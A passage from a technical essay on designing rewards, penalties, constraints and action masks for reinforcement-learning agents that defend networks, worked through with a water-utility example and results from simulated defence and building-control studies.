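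Failing to set the potential to zero at the end of a run can create an accidental penalty. If training stops after 100 steps with the segment still isolated and γ is 0.99, the agent is left with a penalty of about 3.7 units. That would discourage isolation late in a run but hardly at all early on, when there is time to reconnect.

To discourage isolation for as long as it lasts, the designer must add a penalty that the agent doesn't get back later, such as 1 unit for every step that the segment is down. The penalties for a restore in CAGE 2 and a reset at the water-tank site are both of this kind, and such penalties can change the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that any bonus that is not a difference of potentials may lead to a worse policy on the original task, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. This is a reason for caution with an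 ordinary shaping bonus, but a penalty that enforces a norm is meant to change the policy, since the utility wants the agent to give up some reward.

Shaping can give the agent a head start. Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Wiewiora (2003) that, for simple Q-learning with a table of values, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of at zero. The potential is then a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects with experience. Klassen notes that the best guess would be the true value of each state under the optimal policy, which the designer doesn't know. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bonus will save any time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the amount saved depends on the potential chosen.

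With neural networks, reward changes that don't alter the best policy can still affect what the agent learns. Bates and colleagues found that adding a constant to every reward, in the version of PPO they used, produced large errors in the value estimates, which outweighed the policy updates. They got consistent results after separating the policy and value networks and tuning the training further. They also leave open whether anyone can build a suitable potential for network defence, where the agent can't see the true state. This seems less of an obstacle in a simulator, since the training program has access to the true state and the bonuses cancel regardless of what the agent can see. An agent that keeps learning on a live network would have to compute its potential from its belief about the state.

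### Weights large enough to put a norm first

Ethics shaping, which Wu and Lin proposed in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, has a similar name but the opposite purpose. It adds a reward for ethical conduct that is meant to change the best policy. If this reward comes from records of what people did, the agent learns their habits, good or bad. An agent trained on the logs of a security team that routinely disconnects contractors would learn to do the same.

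The size of the added reward is a separate difficulty. If it is too small, the agent will break the norm whenever the task pays enough. Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, introduced an algorithm that designs the agent's training environment automatically. It begins with two separate rewards, one for the task and one for ethical conduct, and combines them as

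r₀ + w × rₑ

The method, known as ethical embedding, computes a weight w at which every optimal policy puts ethics first and pursues the task only as far as ethics allows. It involves three steps. The algorithm finds all the policies that would be best for some positive weight. From these it picks the one with the highest ethical value and the runner-up. It then solves for the weight at which the first overtakes the second:

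w > (V₀′ − V₀*) / (Vₑ* − Vₑ′)

Starred values are for the most ethical policy, and primed values are for the runner-up. The numerator is the task reward the agent gives up by following the most ethical policy, and the denominator is the ethical value it gains.

In the group's worked example, an agent walking to its destination finds rubbish blocking the way. It can push the rubbish aside, at the risk of hitting someone, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Using the bin is worth 0.59 in task reward and 0.24 in ethical value. The next-best policy, which never hits anyone but leaves the rubbish on the ground, is worth 1.43 and 0.12. The weight on ethical value must therefore exceed (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7 for the agent to use the bin.

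A weight of 1,000 would also work, but the method uses the smallest weight that guarantees ethical behaviour. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that this is to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. Finding this weight requires a complete model of the environment, or at least a good estimate of each policy's value. The weight must be recomputed whenever the task reward changes. If the utility set the loss from an attack at 1,000 units instead of 100, the weights in the table at the start of this section would all need to be ten times as large.

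The value of the guarantee depends on how well the ethical reward is specified. If the utility defines ethical conduct as minimizing harm to users, then the most ethical response to the 90% alert is to watch. Ethical embedding would set the weight just above 81, and the agent would never slow or block anyone, whatever the attackers did. The guarantee also requires that a fully ethical policy exist. An agent that acts on uncertain alerts will sometimes cut off a legitimate user, so if the norm is "never make a false block", the only policy certain to comply is one that blocks nobody.

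Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the method to several values at once. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that must respect safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own task). The vehicle behaves differently depending on how the designers rank the three. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the approach assumes that the designers can rank all the values and that achievement never comes first. The utility's designers would therefore have to decide in advance whether keeping intruders out is an ethical value or just the agent's task. It could be either, since an intruder who controls the pumps can hurt the same people as a false block would.

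### Ranking objectives without a weight

An agent can also follow a ranking directly, using a lexicographic objective. It compares policies on the highest-ranked goal and considers the next goal only to break ties. This needs no exchange rate between goals, but a strict ranking leads to extreme behaviour. If security ranks above harm to users, the utility's agent isolates the control segment in response to the 90% alert. It also blocks all 40 of the weakest alerts, because even a small reduction in attack loss outranks any number of disconnected users. If harm to users ranks above security, the agent only watches, whatever the alert.

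Ranking goals is more useful with a tolerance. If the agent considers every action that keeps expected attack loss within a set level, and chooses the one that harms users least, its objective is the necessity test in the form that English courts use. With a level of 10 units, it slows the connection in the 90% alert, as before. The tolerance makes the highest-ranked goal behave like a limit. There is a separate theory of training policies under limits, in which the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, is adjusted automatically.

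Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate during training. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward that is a list of numbers, one for each objective, instead of a single total. The utility could train several policies that weigh attack loss against false blocks differently, compare them in simulation, and then choose one. Vamplew et al. (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single number may be inadequate when values conflict or when several groups have a stake. Here the groups would include the security team, the pump operators and the hospital that relies on the utility's readings. They would still have to weigh one harm against another, but they could do so after seeing the simulation results.

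Defence agents mostly use single-number rewards. One exception is a 2025 method for industrial control systems by Yue and colleagues. It combines multi-objective optimisation with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Le and Stadler group it with methods that have no formal model of the system. Without such a model, it is impossible to tell how close the agent comes to the best achievable policy.

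### Testing simple rewards against detailed ones

Bates and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested how much a defence agent benefits from detailed penalties in its reward. They trained agents with five rewards in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. They repeated the training 25 times for each reward and configuration, then ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

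In Yawning Titan, 2 to 50 machines, or nodes, form a chain. The attacker enters at a fixed node and attacks in 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeed. The agent can scan the network, restore a node, or place a decoy. A sparse reward gives the agent a score in only a few states, while a dense reward gives it one at almost every step.

| Reward | What the agent receives at each step in Yawning Titan | Average compromised nodes |
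| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised node, plus charges of 0.5 for restoring, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing | 6.21 |

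These averages cover all network sizes and come from agents trained with PPO. The gap was similar with a deep Q-network (DQN), at 1.12 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 5.44 for the complex dense one. The sparse negative reward did badly with both algorithms. Bates and colleagues explain that as an agent trained on this reward improves, total compromise becomes rarer, so the agent receives less information to learn from.

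Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a measure that doesn't depend on any of those rewards. Bates and colleagues counted compromised nodes, but they had to correct for a flaw in the simulators. The attacker and the defender take turns within each time step, so if the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it before the step ends, the reward and the next observation show a clean network. The study's "ground truth" score therefore uses the larger of two counts, one taken in the middle of the step and one at the end.

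When the attacker moved first, agents trained with the sparse positive reward earned a perfect 100 points in every 100-step episode, although the attacker took a node in nine steps out of ten. No defender could have done better, because the attack always succeeded before the defender could act. But an operator who looked only at the reward would have concluded that nobody had got in. On a real control network, an intruder might use even brief access to copy a password.

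The order of moves also affected how well the agents did. In the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, agents trained with either of the two sparse rewards for a clean network learned the best possible policy in all 25 runs, while those trained with either dense reward never did. When the order varied, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, every agent did much worse. With the best reward, an average of 18 of the 50 nodes were compromised, compared with 31 for the complex dense reward. A real attacker doesn't take turns, so the varied order is the more relevant test.

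The two dense rewards give a fairer test of action penalties than the headline comparison of 2.00 against 6.21, because they differ only in those penalties, while the rewards in the headline comparison also differ in how they score compromised nodes. Adding action penalties to the dense reward barely changed the average number of compromised nodes, which was 6.21 with them and 6.29 without. The penalties also cut the number of restores per 100 steps from 88 to 81 when the attacker moved first, from 60 to 41 when the defender did, and from 89 to 81 when the order varied. On this evidence, the action penalties reduced restores as intended, with little loss of security on average. The loss was larger with DQN, where compromised nodes rose from 3.80 to 5.44. The poor performance of the dense rewards in Yawning Titan seems to come mainly from the penalty for each compromised node.

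MiniCAGE is more realistic, with 13 machines in three zones. The attacker must pass from the staff computers through the enterprise machines to reach the operational server. The agent chooses among 145 actions. The sparse positive reward gives 1 unit when no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the staff zone, and the sparse negative reward subtracts 1 unit when the attacker disrupts the operational server. The dense reward uses the standard CAGE 2 penalties.

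| Reward in MiniCAGE | Average compromised machines | Average in the worst 5% of cases | Disruptions of the operational server per episode | Restores per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

Sparse rewards do only slightly better on average here, and the 95% confidence intervals for the sparse positive and standard rewards overlap slightly. The standard reward did much better in the worst cases. It also protected the operational server far better, with about one disruption in 33 episodes, compared with more than one in every four episodes for the sparse positive reward. Oddly, the agents penalised only for disrupting the server allowed the most disruptions. A fading signal is a less convincing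 explanation here than in Yawning Titan, since these agents were still penalised about five times an episode.

Bates and colleagues nevertheless prefer the sparse agents' behaviour. With the sparse positive reward, the attacker gained privileged access 22 times per episode, 21 of them on staff computers, where an intruder can do the least damage. With the standard reward, the attacker gained it 34 times, including 22 on enterprise machines and 8 on the operational server. They suggest that the standard agent may protect the server by giving up the enterprise machines and keeping the attacker stuck near the target, a strategy they consider unworkable in practice.

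That judgement depends on what the network is for. Bates and colleagues' main score counts a staff laptop and the operational server as one machine each, which is as much a choice of weights as the CAGE 2 penalties are. A water utility might well accept intruders on several office machines to prevent one disruption of the pumps. When Bates and colleagues scored the same agents with the CAGE 2 penalties, the sparse positive agents had a better median, at −0.97 a step against −1.09, but a worse average, at −1.37 against −0.99, because they occasionally did very badly.

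The figures on restores are the most relevant to proportionality. CAGE 2 applies a penalty of 1 for each restore and the sparse rewards apply none, yet the agents trained with the penalty restored machines more often. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, which equals that for ten steps with an intruder on a staff computer and so gives the agent little reason to clean staff computers. The attacker keeps its route into the enterprise zone, where the agent then has to restore machines repeatedly. The agent made 57 of its 86 restores there. The sparse positive agents made 63 of their 66 restores on staff computers and stopped most attacks there. The restore penalty was meant to reduce disruption, but it probably increased it and moved it to more important machines.

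Overall, however, the agents trained with the sparse positive reward intervened almost as often as the standard agents, with 89 decoys, restores and removals per episode compared with 95. They used "remove", which deletes an intruder's software without rebuilding the machine, 15 times per episode, while the standard agents used it 3 times. Neither simulator's score includes the effect on people using the machines.

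In Yawning Titan, how often agents restored nodes depended on who moved first. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive agents relied almost entirely on decoys and restored a node less than once per episode. When the attacker moved first, they restored a node in all 100 steps, compared with 81 for agents penalized for restoring. Constant restoring is the best policy in that case if only a clean network is rewarded. In a working plant, it would mean rebooting a machine at every step, and a sparse reward has no penalty for that.

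## Limits on how much harm a policy may cause

A penalty reduces the agent's reward for each false block but does not limit how many occur in a day. The utility's managers may want to limit the total instead, for example to an average of two false blocks a day. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping an expected cost below a stated limit.

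### Maximising reward under a limit

A CMDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a second signal c, the cost, and a limit d on its expected total. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, set out the problem in this form:

maximise J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

E[…] is the average over all the ways events could unfold under the policy π. For the utility, the reward is the negative of the attack loss, the cost is 1 for each false block, and d is 2. Each run is one day, with no discounting. In a simulator, the utility can calculate the cost because it knows which connections are legitimate. On a live network, it may learn of a false block only when someone complains.

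Most training methods turn this back into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by using the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that is never negative. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the training program records the rewards and costs.
2. The program improves the policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO, using r − λc as the reward.
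3. The program compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. If there are several limits, each has its own cost signal and multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that an ordinary fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero, so the weight stays at its starting value. Ethical embedding sets its weight before training instead of adjusting it during training.

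Multipliers can save designers a lot of manual tuning. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, trained a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up using limits alone, with the reward set to zero. The limits covered the robot's final pose, the chance of falling and the speed of its legs. None of the five rewards they designed by hand got the robot upright, though they do not rule out that another reward could have.

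### Why no single price gives two false blocks

Suppose the utility charges its agent w units for each false block, and a block always stops an attack. Blocking an alert that has a chance p of being an attack saves 100p units on average and costs w(1 − p). The agent therefore blocks when

100p > w(1 − p)

The two sides are equal at a penalty of about 2 for alerts with a 2% chance of attack, 25 for those with a 20% chance, and 900 for those with a 90% chance.

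| Price per false block | Alerts blocked each day | Expected false blocks | Expected attack loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 2 | All 50 | 45.8 | 0 |
| About 2 to 25 | The ten strongest | 6.6 | 80 |
| 25 to 900 | The two strongest | 0.2 | 240 |
| Above 900 | None | 0 | 420 |

The agent can meet a harm limit of 2 exactly only when the penalty is 25 per unit of harm, which makes blocking a 20% alert and leaving it alone equally good. It must then block about 28% of those alerts at random, because 0.2 + 0.28 × 6.4 ≈ 2. The attack loss is 195.

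That figure of 25 is also the limit's shadow price, which is how much the main objective worsens when the utility tightens the limit by one unit. Cutting the limit from 2 to 1 would add 25 units a day to the attack loss. The shadow price varies with the limit, and below a limit of 0.2 it is 900, because the agent would then have to ignore some alerts that are almost certainly attacks.

The need for randomness is a general feature of CMDPs. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum that, for problems that eventually end and have W limits, some optimal policy chooses at random, once at the start, among W + 1 deterministic policies. Each of these differs from the next in only one state. The utility has one limit, so it chooses between two policies, "block the ten strongest alerts" and "block the two strongest", which differ only in how they treat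 a 20% alert.

The agent can also randomise alert by alert. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, an agent with K limits never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar bound for discounted totals. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens the bound for long-run averages by counting only the limits that bind, so a utility could add limits that have slack without its agent needing to randomise in more states.

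Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, prove a result of this kind for intrusion response. Their system runs copies of a web service on several machines, and a central controller decides when to add another machine. The controller minimizes the average number of machines while keeping the service available for at least a specified share of the time. Under fairly mild conditions, an optimal strategy mixes two rules, each of which adds a machine when the number of healthy ones falls to a certain threshold.

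The limit there applies to availability and does not cover false blocks. The service counts as available whenever few enough machines have crashed or been compromised for the remaining copies to answer correctly. Separate controllers rebuild a machine once the probability that an attacker has compromised it passes a threshold. The limit does not cap needless rebuilds, which count only as a penalty that the controllers weigh against slow recovery.

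### What happens to the multiplier during training

Knowing the right price isn't enough to meet the limit. Suppose the utility's training starts with a multiplier of zero and a step size of 0.5, and that in each round the agent learns the best policy for the current multiplier:

| Round | Multiplier | Alerts blocked | Expected false blocks | Change in multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
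| 1 | 0 | All 50 | 45.8 | +21.9 |
| 2 | 21.9 | Ten | 6.6 | +2.3 |
| 3 | 24.2 | Ten | 6.6 | +2.3 |
| 4 | 26.5 | Two | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 25.6 | Two | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 24.7 | Ten | 6.6 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 27.0 | Two | 0.2 | −0.9 |

The multiplier soon settles near 25, but the policy keeps switching between two extremes. In the long run, the agent blocks ten alerts in 28% of the rounds, so the average over training meets the limit, although no single round does. A team that stopped training after round 6 would deploy a policy that makes more than three times the permitted number of false blocks. If the team instead saved both policies and picked one at random each morning, it would meet the limit on average.

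*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, shows the same behaviour in a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy swings between its extremes indefinitely if the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but converges, with some oscillation, if the multiplier changes faster. According to the post, nearly all the CMDP papers that use two learning speeds make the multiplier the slower one, which is the arrangement that fails to converge.

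Neural networks change gradually, so real training runs usually change less abruptly than the table. But the multiplier still rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. According to Belouadah and colleagues, this delay makes the policy unsafe while the multiplier is small and too cautious once it has grown too large. Their method adds an immediate correction that lasts only while the policy exceeds the limit. On simulated robot tasks, this brought policies back within their limits faster.

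### Counting blocks instead of tossing a coin

Random decisions are awkward for a utility company because the agent might disconnect only one of two engineers who triggered identical alerts, and no one could explain why. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same objection for websites and self-driving cars, where random decisions are hard to explain and to account for.

Banning randomness increases the attack loss if the agent responds only to the current alert. The agent must then treat all 20% alerts alike, so its best option within the limit is to block the two strongest alerts each day, with an attack loss of 240. In larger problems, even checking whether a deterministic policy of this kind can meet the limits may be computationally infeasible. The blog post shows that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

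A counter avoids most of this cost. If the state includes the number of 20% alerts that the agent has blocked so far today, the agent can block the first two and leave the other six alone:

| Daily policy | Expected false blocks | Expected attack loss | Days with more than two false blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the ten strongest alerts | 6.6 | 80 | Nearly all |
| Block the two strongest | 0.2 | 240 | None |
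| Block the two strongest and 28% of the 20% alerts at random | 2.0 | 195 | 32% |
| Block the two strongest and the first two 20% alerts | 1.8 | 200 | 12% |

The counting policy loses only 5 units a day more than the random one. The agent can avoid this extra loss by blocking a third 20% alert every fourth day, so that it averages exactly 2 false blocks and an attack loss of 195. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a fixed rotation like this is optimal when there is a single limit on a long-run average.

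Counting also works better when conditions change. If the faulty sensor from the earlier example produced 20% alerts at a rate of 80 a day, the random policy would still block 28% of them and cut off about 18 legitimate connections a day, even though it met the limit throughout training. The counting policy would still cut off 1.8.

If a policy blocks the first two alerts each day, an attacker can set off two decoy alerts in the morning and attack in the afternoon. A better policy would save some blocks for stronger evidence. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, study a defender with a fixed number of actions, the last of which cuts off all outside access. The state includes the number of actions left. The optimal policy acts when the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold, which rises as the actions run out.

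The count includes correct blocks as well as false ones, because the agent rarely knows at once whether a block was right. In the worst case, all four of the counting policy's blocks would hit legitimate users, whereas the random policy could in principle block ten.

### Penalties and limits in building control

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with limits for controlling the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of simulated office buildings, where every zone's temperature must stay within its comfort band. The study used a public competition that scores a controller on comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, weighted 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with lower scores being better.

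The first controller tested doesn't learn a policy. Every five minutes, it uses a model of the building to predict the result of each possible action and takes the best one. One version considers only actions that it predicts will keep temperatures within the band. The other considers every action but penalizes each degree outside the band.

This penalty differs from the utility's price per false block, which applies even to the first two blocks of the day. A zone inside its comfort band incurs no penalty. According to optimisation theory, if a penalty begins only where the limit is broken, any weight above the shadow price leads to the same solution as the limit itself.

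The results matched the theory. Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price by lowering the penalty weight and comparing the comfort lost with the energy and carbon saved. It was about 0.15 on the competition's scale, roughly a quarter of the competition's 0.6 weight on comfort. On 30 training scenarios, the penalty with the best weight scored 0.2% better than the limit, a negligible difference.

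The tuned weight did not carry over to new buildings. It scored 3.9% worse than the limit on 48 unseen buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A weight about a third as large scored only 7.5% worse than the limit in training but 379% worse on the unseen buildings. A very large weight works everywhere, but it has the same effect as the limit.

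Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, using either a fixed penalty with the competition's own weights, a Lagrange multiplier, or projection. Projection replaces any action that would break the requirement with the nearest one that a model predicts will meet it. The table gives the total loss per step in thousandths, with the part due to comfort in brackets.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
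| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept people comfortable from the start because the model already contained what the other two methods had to learn by making rooms too hot or cold. But its energy and carbon costs rose late in training. Chen and colleagues haven't found the cause. One possible cause is that the learning algorithm credits the action the policy proposed, while the building receives the corrected one.

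Training with the fixed penalty never produced a policy that kept rooms comfortable, although the penalty's weight was four times the shadow price. In theory, the best policy under the penalty is the same as under the limit, so the difficulty is in learning it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal is too weak, because all the zones in a building share one reward and discomfort in any single zone hardly affects it. The rising multiplier amplifies that signal.

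The Lagrangian policies ended with the lowest total loss but exceeded their limit on comfort loss. After 3 million steps, comfort loss in the test scenarios was 1.6 in the table's units, and the limit was 0.3. The multiplier was still rising, because comfort loss in training fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that no policy can meet the limit. That doesn't seem to be true here, since projection kept comfort loss well below 0.3 in the same test scenarios.

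The final ranking is tentative because only two runs of each method went past 400,000 steps, and the two Lagrangian runs finished far apart, at 21 and 35. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the best learned policy, a Lagrangian policy after 1.2 million steps, scored 0.035, while the model-based controller with a hard limit scored 0.012.

### What a limit on an average permits

A policy limited to an average of two false blocks a day can still exceed two on many days. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) measured how often this kind of overrun happens in a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 25 per episode. An agent with a limit on its average cost averaged 24.4 but exceeded 25 in 36% of episodes. Its average cost in those episodes was 46.

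A limit on the average can also allow rare disasters. Suppose the agent makes no false blocks for 364 days, then isolates the control segment on the last day of the year and cuts off 600 legitimate connections. It averages 1.6 false blocks a day over the year, which is within the limit.

An average limit on harm can even push an agent towards extremes, including the drastic measures that the limit may be meant to prevent. In the 90% alert from earlier, slowing the connection leaves an attack loss of 9 and does 1 unit of harm to users, while isolating the segment leaves no loss and does 8 units of harm. Suppose that blocking leaves a loss of 6 and does 4 units of harm, and that the utility sets an average limit of 4 on harm. Blocking every time would meet the limit exactly. But the agent does better by isolating the segment in 43% of cases and slowing the connection in the rest, which keeps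 the average harm at 4 and reduces the average loss from 6 to 5.1.

In most planning problems, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, a property called Bellman's principle. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this property can fail when the limit is on expected behaviour. For example, an agent that has already made six false blocks by noon may keep blocking, because quieter days keep the average within the limit.

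**Tail limits.** A limit can apply to the worst cases instead of the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of days. At 1%, the CVaR is 164 false blocks for the agent that cuts off 600 connections once a year and 3.6 for the counting policy. A ceiling of 5 would rule out the first agent and allow the counting policy.

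Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a related limit on the expected amount by which an episode's cost exceeds its budget. They also include the cost so far in the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. In the driving task, their agent went over budget in 9% of episodes instead of 36%, and its reward fell by only about 2%. An agent trained for that one budget went over in fewer than 1% of episodes, but its reward was about 11% lower than with the average limit.

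Tail limits are harder to check. Only ten of every 1,000 simulated days fall in the worst 1%, and the estimate will miss any kind of disaster that the simulator leaves out.

Chen and colleagues' projection method applies the comfort requirement at each step, so a cool morning can't make up for an overheated afternoon. Limits like this also remove the need for randomness. According to *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), mixing a safe action with one that breaks the limit can help under an average limit, but not if the limit must hold at every step and the state includes the remaining budget. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) similarly proves that when an agent can't see the full state, some deterministic policy is optimal if the limit must hold from every point onwards.

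However, a limit on each step doesn't control the total harm, just as a tolerance for each alert doesn't. Even if the utility forbade any block that is more likely than not to hit a legitimate user, a fault that produced 200 of the 90% alerts a day would still lead to 20 false blocks a day.

**Limits for each group.** An overall limit doesn't control who bears the harm. Suppose contractors trigger two of the eight 20% alerts each day and staff trigger six. An agent that always blocks the two contractor connections, along with the two strongest alerts, averages 1.8 false blocks a day and stays within its limit. But it cuts off nearly every legitimate contractor connection that triggers an alert, while staff who trigger the same 20% alerts keep working.

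The utility could give each group its own limit in proportion to its share of these alerts, at 0.45 false blocks a day for contractors and 1.35 for staff. The agent would then block about 28% of the 20% alerts in each group. Treating the groups alike doesn't reduce security here, because the evidence against both is equally strong. If the contractors' alerts were more often real attacks, the shadow prices of the two limits would show how much security the utility gives up by doing so. The hospital's pressure readings could have a separate limit close to zero, so that avoiding blocks on the guest Wi-Fi could not offset cutting off the hospital.

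Training a policy under many limits at once is practical. Ramirez and colleagues cite work that applied fairness limits to 100 sub-groups simultaneously. In a harder driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set a separate budget and multiplier for each of three harms: entering hazardous areas, touching vases and moving them. Relaxing only the budget for hazards roughly doubled that kind of harm and hardly changed the other two.

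### When a penalty is the better choice

A limit can cause more harm than it prevents. Under a limit of two false blocks a day, each false block avoided adds 25 units of attack loss. If the managers think a false block does only 10 units of harm, the limit is too strict. A penalty of 10 per false block would serve them better, and they should accept the resulting 6.6 false blocks a day. If they put the harm at 100 units, the limit is too loose, and a penalty of 100 would reduce false blocks to 0.2 a day.

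Chen and colleagues found the same crossover in their buildings when they rescored their model-based controllers with less weight on comfort. When the weight was above the shadow price, about 0.15, the hard limit was as good as the best penalty. At a weight of 0.06 the best penalty scored 1.8% better, and at 0.006 28% better, because keeping every room comfortable used energy that counted for more in the score than the comfort did.

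On this argument, a designer who knows exactly how bad each false block is doesn't need a limit. But few utilities know that, and the harm from a tenth false block in one day may be much greater than from the first. It is also easier to hold people to a limit than to a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues note that anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and that relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. The shadow price shows managers who choose a limit of 2 that they are valuing a false block at 25 units, so they can reconsider if that seems wrong.

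Limits are often easier to set up as well. Ramirez and colleagues ran one test in which a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 worked. They still recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, such as a mild wish for fewer reboots.

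Fixed penalties also work better than hard limits when no policy can satisfy every requirement. Suppose the utility asks for at most 0.2 false blocks and an attack loss of at most 100 a day. With 0.2 false blocks, the lowest possible loss is 240, so both multipliers would rise without end. Fixed penalties would still produce a compromise. A hard limit needs a fallback rule, such as the one in Chen and colleagues' controller, which first makes the violation as small as possible and then minimises cost. Here, someone would have to decide in advance which of the two limits to relax.

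## Actions the agent is never allowed to take

A policy that keeps its average harm within a limit may still isolate the control segment if it does so rarely enough. A prohibition removes the action regardless of its reward. It also applies from the start of training, whereas an agent under a penalty has to cause the harm many times before it learns to avoid it.

### Masks, shields and projections

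*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how they handle a forbidden action. All of these methods use a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a check has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

A mask acts before the agent chooses. It gives forbidden actions zero probability and rescales the rest:

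π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (total probability of the permitted actions)

Suppose the water utility's policy assigns a probability of 10% to watching a connection, 30% to slowing it, 20% to blocking it and 40% to isolating the control segment. Masking isolation reduces its probability to zero and raises the others to 17%, 50% and 33%.

A shield checks the action the agent has chosen, usually by predicting its consequences with a model, and executes the action if it passes. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a random permitted action or one from a backup controller.

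A projection, which Chen and colleagues also used in their buildings, substitutes the nearest permitted action, so it suits actions that are quantities, such as pump speeds. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed one with data-centre cooling in mind. Their "safety layer" learns from logged data how much a reading, such as a temperature, changes in one step for each unit of action. If the reading is now c, its sensitivity is g and its ceiling is C, a proposed action a that would break the ceiling becomes

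a* = a − λg, where λ = (c + g·a − C) / (g·g)

Suppose the water pressure is 5.0 bar, the ceiling is 5.3 bar, and each percentage point of extra pump speed adds 0.02 bar. The agent selects a 25-point increase in pump speed, which would raise the pressure to 5.5 bar. Then λ = 0.2 / 0.0004 = 500, so the layer subtracts 10 points and the pump speeds up by 15. In four simulated tasks, agents with this layer never left the permitted region, while agents penalized for approaching its edge often did.

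The three methods require different knowledge of the plant. A mask requires checking every action in the current state, which is easy for the utility's handful of responses but slow for a grid with thousands of switch settings. A shield requires checking only the proposed action and knowing one safe substitute. A projection requires knowing how the outcome varies with the action and how to measure the distance between actions. The utility's responses have no obvious distance measure, since it is unclear whether "block the connection" or "ask an operator" is nearer to "isolate the segment".

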